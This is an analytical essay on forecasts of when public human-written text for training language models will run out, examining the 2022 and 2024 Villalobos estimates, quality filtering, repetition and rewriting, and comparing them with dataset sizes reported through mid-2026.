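The paper assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of this text. It bases the range on two studies that measured different things.

When Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb, their quality filters discarded 50.8% of the English text. Filtering and duplicate removal together discarded 75.4%. The 2024 paper puts the loss from filtering at only about 30%.

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether discarding part of an already filtered dataset would improve a model. It used a 52-billion-parameter language model to score each passage by its perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and then trained small models on the passages with the lowest, middle or highest scores. The most predictable passages made the worst training text. Compared with keeping everything, keeping the middle 50% lowered the small model's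 perplexity on other web text by 0.97%, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%.

These gains are small, and most of the models had only 124 million parameters. Every model of that size processed 33 billion tokens, while the full dataset had 7.6 billion, so a model trained on 30% of the dataset went over the same text more than 14 times. When Marion and colleagues fine-tuned their models for six language tasks, no pruning method was best on all of them. The study supports the idea that a developer can discard half of a filtered dataset with little harm to the model, but it doesn't show how much text a developer could keep if text were scarce.

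The 2024 paper also misreads one of the study's numbers. A footnote treats the 7.6 billion tokens, about 20% of a Common Crawl snapshot, as the result of filtering, but Marion and colleagues took a random sample to save computation. Half of 20% is 10%, the bottom of the published range, so the mistake may have made the range too low.

The 10–40% range is reasonable as a share of raw text but too low as a share of text that a developer has already cleaned. RefinedWeb's quarter, which falls near the middle of the range, is a share of text that still contains duplicates. Marion and colleagues' 30–50% is a share of text from which filters had already removed repetitive, garbled and explicit documents. Keeping 30–50% of RefinedWeb would leave 7–12% of the original English text.

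The indexed web is closer to raw text. The estimate counts pages, so an article that appears on several pages is counted several times. However, Google leaves some low-quality pages out of its index, so the index may be cleaner than Common Crawl.

RefinedWeb's final size provides another check. Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens include roughly 59 trillion in English, if English pages are of average length. Penedo and colleagues extracted 5 trillion tokens from these, a yield of 8.5%, below the bottom of the range. One likely reason is that they measured the 75.4% loss after stripping menus and advertisements. The 1,000 RefinedWeb pages sampled in the 2024 paper averaged 621 to 653 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, while the estimate of the indexed web assumes 1,750 tokens per page.

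A yield of 8.5% would reduce the usable part of the indexed web from about 100 trillion tokens to 43 trillion and bring the exhaustion date forward by almost a year. This estimate is pessimistic because RefinedWeb's duplicate removal was unusually strict and Common Crawl has grown since the team used it.

### The multiplier for repetition

Villalobos and colleagues took the last factor, a multiplier of 3 to 15, from the repetition experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, then cut the upper end to 5. By the formula from those experiments, a multiplier of 3 requires about three passes over the data, 5 requires between five and six, and 15 requires about 38. The cut is sensible because few developers would have the compute for 38 passes over the largest dataset they can assemble. In later measurements, four passes were worth 2.8 to 3.4 times the unique text, which supports the lower half of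 the remaining range.

The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are 20% and 3.9. Multiplying 510 trillion tokens by both gives 395 trillion, which matches the published figure. That figure represents only about 100 trillion distinct tokens of web text. A developer would use the full effective stock by training on those tokens about four times.

### Demand and the median of 2028

Like the 2022 paper, the 2024 revision projected demand both from the past growth of datasets and from the computing power developers are likely to have. This time it combined the two projections into one, with a median exhaustion year of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, still cites that interval, with the qualification "under certain assumptions".

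A hand calculation reproduces the forecast's median. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If datasets grow from that size by a factor of 2.4 a year, they reach 400 trillion tokens at the start of 2028. They reach 100 trillion, the low end of the interval for the stock, in mid-2026, and 1,000 trillion in early 2029. Uncertainty about the stock therefore explains the early end of the forecast but not the years from 2029 to 2032, which depend on datasets growing more slowly.

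Because of the multiplier for repetition, the two projections may need different limits. The computation-based projection counts every token a model processes, including repeats, so its limit should be the effective stock. If the historical trend still counts each token only once, as it did in 2022, its limit should be the 100 trillion distinct tokens, which it reaches in mid-2026. A developer could then continue to train on more tokens until about 2028, but only by repeating old ones.

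An appendix to the paper tries to work out how much companies would choose to overtrain. In this model, a company has a fixed amount of computation to divide between training a model and running it for customers. It chooses the model size, the amount of text and the price that bring the highest profit. Demand follows

tokens sold = constant × quality^r × price^(−h)

where quality is the inverse of the part of the loss that better training can remove. A high r means that customers care a lot about quality, and a high h means that they care a lot about price. Villalobos and colleagues reasoned that r must be above about 7, since otherwise profits would not rise with spending on training.

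The most profitable choice is close to compute-optimal training when r is 7 and h is 1.1. Raising h to 2 leads to about fivefold overtraining, because cheaper answers bring in many more customers. When r is 10 and h is 2.4, overtraining increases with the budget and reaches about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. These values were chosen to explore the range of outcomes, not measured from demand, so the model shows that heavy overtraining could be profitable but not how likely that is.

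The dates follow from the square-root rule. Fivefold overtraining uses 2.2 times as much text for the same computation. Datasets grow by that factor in 11 months, so the date moves from 2028 to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining uses ten times as much text, which equals 2.6 years of growth and moves the date to 2025.

Developers who run out of new text can train ever larger models on the text they have. The paper estimates that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as up to 100 times more computation would if text were unlimited. Achieving that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times more computation, which would allow three to six more years of progress, at a slowing rate. The paper predicts that by then new methods, such as training on text generated by models, will have made up for the shortage.

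### The reasons the authors gave

Two months before the new paper came out, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Quach that his team had become less sure that developers needed to train only on high-quality text. The team thought that a wider range of text "might still be useful", though perhaps less so. On this view, ordinary web text is worse than curated text but good enough to let datasets keep growing.

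The June summary makes the stronger claim that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated text. Villalobos and colleagues cited RefinedWeb for this and credited it with a fivefold increase in their estimate of the high-quality stock. They credited repetition with a further factor of 2 to 5, compared with 3 to 5 in the paper. Using a single stock requires only the weaker claim that a developer who runs out of books can use filtered web pages without a large loss. The experiments with English text support this fairly well.

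About half of the 2022 high-quality stock was already web text, although Quach's article describes the earlier forecast as covering only text that people had edited for accuracy, such as news articles and Wikipedia. The 2024 revision differed by estimating the web text directly.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* repeats the two reasons and describes the new projections as slightly different from the old ones. It also presents 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl and 510 trillion for the indexed web as estimates of the effective stock, although neither figure includes the reduction for quality or the multiplier for repetition.

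### What moved the date by four years

The two stated factors are too small to explain the new stock of 400 trillion tokens. Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 2 to 5 gives 10 to 25, which would turn the old 11 trillion tokens into 110 to 280 trillion. Reaching 400 trillion takes a factor of about 36.

Most of the gap comes from the web text. The usable stock of about 100 trillion tokens is nine times the old high-quality stock. At growth of 2.4 times a year, that increase adds about 2.5 years to the forecast, and the multiplier for repetition adds about 1.5 years. Together they account for the move from 2024 to 2028.

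The web had hardly grown. Common Crawl was estimated at 96 trillion words, or about 120 trillion tokens, in 2022 and at 130 trillion tokens in 2024. Google's index had fluctuated for a decade without a clear trend. Villalobos and colleagues found this surprising because the number of internet users was growing by 1.8% a year. They suggested that dead links may offset new pages, that Google may keep its index to a fixed size, or that their methods may miss growth outside the West.

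The 2022 figures would therefore have given a larger stock under the new rule. Taking 10–40% of the 2022 paper's estimate for Common Crawl gives 12 to 48 trillion tokens, and even the low end exceeds that paper's high-quality stock.

The hand calculation below uses the paper's figures to break down the ninefold increase further. It starts with the English pages in Common Crawl, the kind of text used in the RefinedWeb experiments, and then extends the count to more text. It uses the midpoints for the usable share (20%) and repetition (3.9).

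| Stock | Tokens | Increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 high-quality stock | 11 trillion | – | – |
| Usable English text in Common Crawl | 12 trillion | almost none | under a month |
| Adding other languages | 26 trillion | 2.2 times | 0.9 years |
| Adding the rest of Google's index | 102 trillion | 3.9 times | 1.6 years |
| Adding repetition | 395 trillion | 3.9 times | 1.5 years |

Replacing the old mixture with filtered English web text leaves the stock almost the same size. Nearly all of the ninefold increase comes from languages other than English and from pages that Common Crawl does not have. The finding about web text still matters because it justifies counting web pages without a matching supply of books.

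The evidence for those additions is weaker. Penedo and colleagues measured the usable share only on English pages. Pages missing from Common Crawl may be better or worse than those in it, and a developer other than Google would first have to collect them. A developer limited to Common Crawl would have 26 trillion usable tokens, or about 100 trillion with repetition, and by the same calculation would reach the limit in mid-2026.

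Faster growth in demand offset part of the effect of the larger stock. At the 2022 paper's dataset growth rate of 69% a year, a stock 36 times larger would have postponed exhaustion by almost seven years, to 2031.

### The two papers compared

The 2022 figures in tokens are conversions at 0.8 words per token.

| | 2022, high-quality | 2022, all text | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Words | Words | Tokens |
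| Sources | Books, papers and code, plus web text in proportion | Five models of speech, internet use and web pages | Pages in Google's index |
| Languages | Mostly English | Described as English, but some models cover all languages | All |
| Speech and private messages | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Quality rule | Sources that developers already used | None | 10–40% of the text |
| Repetition | None | None | 3 to 5 times |
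| Size | 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens) | 741 trillion words (930 trillion tokens) | About 400 trillion tokens, from 100 trillion distinct ones |
| Median date | 2024 | 2032 or 2040 | 2028 |
| Interval | 2023–2025 (90%) | 2028–2039 or 2034–2048 (90%) | 2026–2032 (80%) |

The distinct text in the new stock is about nine times as large as the old high-quality stock and about a ninth as large as the old stock of all text.

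The larger 2022 stock had included phone calls and messages. The 2024 revision left out private text because competing companies control it and using it would raise legal problems, but still estimated the amount. For Facebook, it assumed that 3 billion users each write one post and five comments a month, for a total of about 100 trillion tokens. Dividing by Facebook's 3.6% share of web traffic gives roughly 3,000 trillion tokens for all closed platforms. The same method gives a total of 580 trillion when based on Instagram, 1,370 trillion when based on Twitter, and 140 trillion when based on Reddit, which is public and served as a check. The geometric mean of the four totals is 760 trillion.

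Private messages would add more than 1,000 trillion tokens, though the authors doubted that these are as useful for training as web text. The paper's total for the whole web, including private text, is 3,100 trillion tokens, about six times the indexed web. If the same share of this total were usable, exhaustion would come two years later. The 2024 paper still has a small stock and a large one, but it divides them by access instead of quality and gives an exhaustion date only for the small one.

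The 2024 revision counts books and papers only if they appear on pages that Google lists. The 2022 midpoints for digital books and papers add up to about 2.3 trillion tokens, or 2% of the distinct text in the new stock. Adding all of those tokens would postpone the exhaustion date by nine days. Adding every book title ever published, roughly 20 trillion tokens, would postpone it by only two and a half months. The 2 million printed books proposed for Project Panama would postpone it by about one day.

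## How the quality cutoff changes the size of the stock

The 2024 paper still divides text into usable and unusable, but it draws the line between individual pages instead of kinds of source. Under Villalobos and colleagues' working definition, one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. That definition ranks whole datasets, but a developer applying a cutoff needs a score for every page.

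### How a classifier scores a page

Developers can't train a separate model to test each of several billion pages, so they predict a page's value from its text. For their web dataset FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page earns one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It reaches three points if it also suits school use and introduces key ideas coherently.

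The team then used 410,000 of these ratings to train a classifier that needs much less computation. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and the classifier computes their weighted sum and rounds it to a whole score. On the remaining 50,000 pages, the classifier's selections at a cutoff of 3 matched Llama 3's with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of good pages that were selected with the share of selected pages that were good. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processor time.

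A page's score measures its value for a particular purpose. FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages that score at least 3. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also better at predicting arXiv papers, with perplexity falling from 32.3 to 23.4. But it was worse at predicting Reddit posts, with perplexity rising from 23.8 to 29.9, and slightly worse on books, which the 2022 paper counted as high-quality text.

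### Tokens kept at each cutoff

The team also released a version of FineWeb-Edu with a cutoff of 2. *GneissWeb* (2025) gives its size as 5.4 trillion tokens. Much of this text is repeated, so the table includes *Nemotron-CC*'s estimates of the number of distinct tokens.

| Pages kept | Tokens | Share of FineWeb | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb | 15 trillion | 100% | not given |
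| Score of 2 or more | 5.4 trillion | 36% | 1.1 trillion |
| Score of 3 or more | 1.3 trillion | 9% | 0.2 trillion |

Raising the cutoff by one point removes three quarters of the text. If datasets grow at the rate in the 2024 paper, the smaller stock runs out about 1.6 years earlier. Lowering the usable share from 40% to 10%, the ends of the paper's range, moves the date by nearly the same amount.

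The NVIDIA researchers who built Nemotron-CC thought such strict filters threw away too much. They combined three classifiers, two trained on ratings from large language models and one taken from DCLM-Baseline. They used each classifier to sort the pages into 20 equal groups, then gave each page the highest of its three ranks.

To measure how much the ranks mattered, the researchers took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, 34% of them from a single group. They repeated this for every group and used the test scores to combine the 20 groups into five levels.

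| Level | Tokens | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 553 billion | 13% | 0.55 trillion |
| Medium-high | 504 billion | 12% | 1.06 trillion |
| Medium | 2,023 billion | 46% | 3.08 trillion |
| Medium-low | 894 billion | 20% | 3.97 trillion |
| Low | 402 billion | 9% | 4.38 trillion |

Models trained on the top group were much better than those trained on any other, while the next seven groups, which make up the medium-high and medium levels, differed little. A cutoff just below the top group is therefore clearly justified, but one within the next seven is close to arbitrary. Moving the cutoff from the top of that range to the bottom multiplies the stock by 5.6, which shifts the forecast by about two years.

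The size of the high-quality stock depends as much on the choice of classifier as on the cutoff, because much of what a single classifier rejects is good text of a kind it was not trained to recognise. In one Common Crawl snapshot, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline classifiers together rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but only 10% of those pages passed both. The three classifiers in Nemotron-CC each accepted between 9% and 14% of the tokens in a sample. Together they accepted 25%, and a model trained on the combined selection was slightly better than one trained on any single classifier's selection.

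The steps before scoring also change the count. The researchers switched to a different text-extraction program and dropped the usual rule-based filters, which increased the high-quality text in 13 snapshots from 80 billion to 127 billion tokens with little effect on test scores.

Nemotron-CC gives a second check on the 2024 estimate of the usable share. Its 4.4 trillion distinct tokens, which include even the low-quality level, are about 7% of the estimated English text in Common Crawl. That is close to RefinedWeb's 8.5% and also below the 10–40% range. The same caveat about menus and advertisements applies.

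### Why no cutoff suits every training run

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) showed that the best cutoff depends on how long the developer trains. The experiments used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A common filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose captions best fit their images. After processing 128 million pairs, the model trained on this filtered set was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million pairs, or about 35 passes through the filtered set, training on the whole pool worked better.

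To predict where such reversals happen, Goyal and colleagues described the error after n examples as

error = a × n^b + d

where b is negative, and a larger negative number means more useful data. They assumed that b shrinks each time the model sees the same data again:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

The constant τ is the number of repeats that halves b. The pool was ranked by a different score, and models were trained on each of the four best tenths. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth. After four passes over the best tenth, another pass was less useful than a first pass over the fourth tenth.

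They used these curves to calculate the best cutoff for each length of training. Keeping the top 10% was best up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Test runs on the combined tenths matched the predictions well.

We can't apply the number of passes at which the best cutoff changes for CLIP models to text. A CLIP model learns by comparing each caption with many images, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that if both pools were ten times larger, the unfiltered one might overtake the filtered one much later.

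Experiments on text show the same trend, though. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks the pages of Nemotron-CC by how well they match benchmark tasks, and compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. The best-performing share rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. These models made one pass over their data, so repetition can't be the cause. The paper suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text.

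In its fitted rule, the best share of text to keep grows with the fourth root of computation. The share rises from 30% at 10²³ operations to 100% at around 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ that Villalobos and colleagues cite for GPT-4. This suggests that the largest developers should filter much less than is best in small experiments, though it is a long extrapolation and Nemotron-CC is already cleaned text.

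The FineWeb team chose a cutoff of 3 over 2 for FineWeb-Edu because it gave better average scores in training runs of 28 billion tokens. But in the NVIDIA researchers' longer runs with larger models, the versions with cutoffs of 2 and 3 had the same average score, 53.2%.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of using no filter. From 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text, they made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of many sizes on each version and on the raw text, repeating the data for as long as it helped or their compute allowed. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Even adding documents with their words in random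 order improved the larger models.

Extrapolating from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens could overtake training on text filtered with RefinedWeb's method at 10³⁰ operations. That is 20 times the computation at which the 2024 paper expects developers to exhaust the stock. Filtering therefore still makes sense for any run planned this decade, though its advantage should keep shrinking.

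### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens ranked by quality and needs 40 trillion for a training run. The developer could keep the best tenth and train on it four times, which by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is worth about 37 trillion fresh tokens, or keep the best 40% and train on it once.

Both options include the best tenth, so the choice depends on the next three tenths. If a token from them is worth a fraction v of a token from the best tenth, the options are equal when

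10 + 30v = 37.3

which gives v = 0.91. The weaker text has to be at least 91% as valuable as the best, or the developer should repeat the best. Chai and Xiong's later measurements make four passes worth only 28 to 34 trillion tokens, which lowers the requirement to between 60% and 80%.

A longer training run makes the lower-quality text more attractive. The table is based on the 2023 formula for both options and on the assumption that all the text loses value at the same rate when repeated.

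| Tokens the run needs | Passes over the best 10% | Passes over the best 40% | Value the weaker text needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion | 4 | 1 | 91% |
| 80 trillion | 8 | 2 | 79% |
| 160 trillion | 16 | 4 | 61% |
| 320 trillion | 32 | 8 | 39% |

The ranking of the pages is the same in every row, but the share a developer should keep can depend on the length of the run. If the weaker text is worth 70% as much as the best, the developer should keep the top 10% of pages for the two shorter runs and the top 40% for the two longer ones.

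No experiment measures v directly, but Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over the best tenth of their data beat one pass over all of it. By the same arithmetic, the other nine tenths were worth less than about 76% as much on average. The next-best three tenths are presumably better than that average, so the choice for the 40-trillion-token run is close but leans towards repetition.

The choice of cutoff could depend on the size of the model. Repetition harms a small, overtrained model less, so its developer can more safely use the stricter cutoff, especially with strong weight decay. A model meant for a wide range of uses has more to gain from the 40%, because a strict classifier removes whole subjects and styles.

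Villalobos and colleagues come close to endorsing a strict cutoff. In a footnote, they infer from Marion and colleagues' experiments that using the rest of the text seems to bring no benefit over repeating the best 10%. But those experiments mostly used very small models, which gain the most from strict filtering.

### Quality as a continuous quantity

Instead of choosing a cutoff, researchers can put quality into the formula that predicts a model's loss. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term Q to the compute-optimal formula:

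loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse. To control Q exactly, the researchers damaged text from C4. They replaced half the tokens with random ones in a chosen share of the documents, and defined Q as the share left intact. They trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of Q from 1 down to 0.5, repeating each combination three times, for 63 runs. Another 63 runs tested translation from English to German.

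In the formula used by Subramanyam and colleagues, dataset size D and quality Q appear in the same term, so a dataset of D tokens with quality Q is worth D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. The fitted γ was about 0.40 for text and 0.17 for translation. For text, β is also about 0.40, so the exponent is close to 1, and damaging half the documents is about as bad as losing them. For translation, the exponent is about 0.7, and a half-damaged dataset is worth 62% of a clean one. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that a dataset's effective size falls more slowly than its quality, but their formula doesn't support this for text.

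On this evidence, very bad text adds almost nothing but does little harm beyond wasting computation. The experiment provides less evidence about pages that are readable but not very informative, such as a shop's product description. Each task used only one size of model, so the fits can't show whether larger models are less affected by poor text.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times a model should repeat high-quality text. The best number depended mainly on how well the model could predict the text, with more repeats being useful when the model could reach a lower loss. Model size had a small effect, and the fraction of unique high-quality text had almost none. Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite, that predictable text became worse for training after fewer repeats. Until somebody resolves this disagreement, forecasters can't safely give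 each quality level its own multiplier for repetition.

### Rewriting poor pages

A language model can change a page's place in the ranking by rewriting the page. For Nemotron-CC, the NVIDIA researchers used a 12-billion-parameter model to paraphrase low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia. They wanted to remove errors and clutter while keeping the information, so the model did not have to supply knowledge of the subject. It turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens of cleaner text.

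The researchers also had the model rewrite good pages, so that developers could use new versions instead of repeating the originals. The model turned 451 billion tokens from these pages into 1.5 trillion tokens of summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. That was about four fifths of all the rewritten text in the dataset, so most of the rewriting added to the supply of good text rather than improving poor text.

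They tested both uses on models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens:

| Training text | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture including low-quality pages | 52.5% | 48.2% |
| The same, with those pages rewritten | 54.0% | 47.1% |
| High-quality pages repeated eight times | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| The same, with four repeats replaced by rewritten text | 56.7% | 53.6% |

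The gains are modest, and rewriting the poor pages lowered the MMLU score. The researchers suspect the rewriting introduced false information, but they did not check whether the new versions were accurate or faithful to the originals. They did not rewrite the medium levels, which made up more than half of the text.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that replacing half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages raised the average score by 1.17 points, to 12.99. Rewritten text worked best when mixed with original web pages, and the quality of the pages being rewritten mattered less when the original pages in the mixture were good. This is fairly direct evidence that rewriting can lift low-quality text above the quality cutoff, although part of the gain may come from the variety of styles in the mixture.

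Rewriting has a limited effect on the size of the stock. If all 336 billion rewritten tokens in Nemotron-CC were as good as the text in its high-quality level, that level would grow by 61% and run out about half a year later. Rewriting the same page many times could yield far more tokens, but they would all draw on the same information. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats paraphrasing and repetition as two ways of expanding a limited dataset and fits a formula for the value of each. In that formula, adding more paraphrased or repeated text lowers the loss only to a minimum set by the original data and the size of the model.

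### One number or a curve

In practice, developers still distinguish high-quality from low-quality text by grading web pages. NVIDIA used the grades in Nemotron-CC to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. For the first 9 trillion, the web text came from the medium, medium-high and high levels. For the last 6 trillion, it came only from the high level. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a similar plan with four grades of web text. Better grades get more weight, and the mixture changes after 60% and 90% of training. *Olmo 3* reports that repeating higher-quality pages more often consistently gave better results than using a single quality cutoff.

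Long training runs leave developers little choice but to use text of several quality grades. The company Reflection pretrained its open model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A run of that length using only the high-quality level of Nemotron-CC would take 43 passes over it.

A forecast could follow the same practice by replacing the single stock with a curve of the amount of text above each quality level. The table below is a rough version. It applies the shares in Nemotron-CC to the 100 trillion distinct usable tokens in the 2024 estimate, and assumes that datasets grow 2.4-fold a year from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024.

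| Text included | Distinct tokens | Date if used once | Date with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13 trillion | early 2024 | late 2025 |
| High and medium-high | 24 trillion | late 2024 | mid-2026 |
| Medium and above | 70 trillion | early 2026 | mid-2027 |
| All usable text | 100 trillion | mid-2026 | early 2028 |

The curve describes a developer's situation better than a single date because the best text runs out about two years before the rest, and in the meantime each addition to the dataset is a little worse than the one before. The 2024 formula doesn't show this because it multiplies the usable share by the value of repetition, which treats the two as independent. They are linked, since a developer who accepts more pages needs fewer passes for the same run.

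A single number is much easier to estimate and to check against events than a curve. Both require a count of pages and a usable share, but the curve also requires a ranking of the pages, and the classifiers disagree about most of the pages at the top. The shares in the table come from English pages and may not hold for other languages. The curve would also add little accuracy, because it spans only a little over two years, less than the 2.6 years that correspond to the tenfold uncertainty in the size of the 2024 stock.

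A single number is therefore enough to forecast when datasets must stop growing, provided that the quality cutoff used to calculate it is stated. The number doesn't show how much worse models become as developers train on lower-ranked text. Showing that would require a curve of the measured value of text at each quality level, and the existing measurements come from models far smaller than those the forecast covers.

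## How the 2022 dates compare with what happened

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues accurately predicted that datasets would reach 9 trillion words in 2024, but they wrongly assumed that developers would then have little good text left to add.

### Datasets reached the mark on time

Villalobos and colleagues gave two median dates for running out of high-quality text, early 2024 and mid-2024. In March 2024, Databricks released DBRX, a model trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and code, or about 9.6 trillion words. In April, Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words. At 4–5% growth a year, the stock of high-quality text would have reached about 9.6 trillion words by then, so DBRX's training set was about as large as the stock and Llama 3's was about 25% larger.

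The match is a little less exact than it looks. Developers usually report how many tokens a model processed, counting repeats, while the forecast counted each word once. OLMo 2, an open model from early 2025, processed 6 trillion tokens by making one and a half passes over a dataset of about 4 trillion. Companies that keep their datasets secret may also have reached the mark before Databricks did.

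The 2022 paper warned that data would then become the main bottleneck and that AI progress might slow, but neither happened. A year after Llama 3, Meta trained a model on 40 trillion tokens, more than three times the supposed limit. Capabilities also kept improving. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*.

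### Growth since 2024

*Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) collects developers' statements about the training data of leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table lists the larger datasets from the tracker, plus the 30 trillion tokens on which Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1. The last column extrapolates from Llama 3 at the growth rate in the 2024 paper, a factor of 2.4 a year.

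| Date | Model | Tokens trained on | Projected largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| September 2024 | Qwen 2.5 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 36 trillion |
| May 2025 | Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 39 trillion |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 23 trillion | 45 trillion |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | 25 trillion | 65 trillion |
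| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 30.5 trillion | 69 trillion |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 75 trillion |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion | 100 trillion |

For a year, datasets grew about as fast as projected. After that, no model in the table exceeded Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, and by June 2026 the projection was two and a half times that number.

Starting from Llama 3 makes the forecast look somewhat worse, because the 2024 paper put the largest datasets of the time at only about 10 trillion tokens. From that base, growth by a factor of 2.4 a year gives 58 trillion tokens by mid-2026, and growth by a factor of about 1.9, the slow end of the paper's range, gives 35 trillion. The largest disclosed dataset is therefore well below the central projection but within its range of uncertainty.

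From April 2024 to June 2026, the record dataset size grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, closer to the 1.7 in the 2022 paper than to the 2.4 that replaced it. This average is a poor basis for extrapolation because it combines one large jump with more than a year of no growth. If it continued, datasets would reach 100 trillion tokens in mid-2028 and 400 trillion in 2031, which is still within the 2024 paper's interval.

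Individual developers show a similar change of pace. Alibaba doubled its Qwen dataset in eight months, the same doubling time that Stanford HAI had quoted from Epoch AI in 2025. The Chinese company Zhipu AI later increased its dataset by 24% in seven months, from 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Even earlier, Google had gone only from 13 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 2 model to 14 trillion for the largest Gemma 3.

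The amount of text written by people has probably grown even less than these totals. Llama 4 learned from images as well as text, and Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on a further 15 trillion tokens of mixed visual and written material. Some datasets also contain a growing share of synthetic text, which other models generate. Arcee AI trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The tracker records more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for that dataset. If the run used all of them, at most 9 trillion tokens came from people, which is less than the high-quality stock of 2022.

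### Where the additional text came from

Developers exceeded the limit forecast in 2022 mainly by using more web text. NVIDIA says that little is known about the exact make-up of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama models, but that web crawls are generally the largest source of training text.

The 2022 paper's estimates imply that Meta must have gone beyond the paper's high-quality stock to train Llama 3. At the midpoints of those estimates, all digital books, scientific papers and public code came to about 3 trillion words, or 3.7 trillion tokens. A developer who used all of them once would still have needed more than 11 trillion tokens from elsewhere to match the size of Llama 3's training data. The high-quality stock allowed for only about half that much web text.

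By the same calculation, 32 trillion of Qwen 3's training tokens, or nine tenths of the total, came from other sources. Alibaba drew on 119 languages and dialects, while the 2022 count was mostly English. Some of those 32 trillion tokens may be synthetic or repeated, but books, papers and code could not have supplied them.

Developers used a larger proportion of web text than the 2022 recipe allowed, and the experiments with filtered web text suggest that this did little harm to model performance.

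### What outsiders cannot check

The table mostly lists models that anyone can download, and it largely omits the developers with the most computing power. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. The pause since April 2025 may therefore apply only to companies that publish their figures.

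Training computation has continued to rise, and outsiders can still estimate it from the hardware a company uses. These estimates don't show how much text the models were trained on, because a developer can use extra computation for a larger model, more passes over the same text, or later stages of training.

Even a published total would not be enough to test the 2024 forecast, which covers only public text written by people. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature (2024) that the company trains its models on public data, non-public data from partners, synthetic data and material from people it employs. Outsiders would need the number of distinct tokens of public, human-written text, and none of the leading companies provides it.

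### The dispute over peak data

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that data had peaked. He compared data to a fossil fuel, saying that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He concluded that pretraining in its existing form would end.

Other researchers had disagreed about the same question in a *Nature* feature by Nicola Jones published that week. Shayne Longpre, who leads a group that audits AI datasets, strongly suspected that the shortage was already affecting developers. Pablo Villalobos, lead author of both forecasts, said "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies".

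Villalobos and Sutskever largely agree about supply. Villalobos told Nature that even ten times as much text would allow only about three more years of growth. They differ over timing, since Villalobos's median date was still more than three years away. He also expected synthetic data, repeated training on the same text and models that learn by interacting with the world to make up for much of the shortage.

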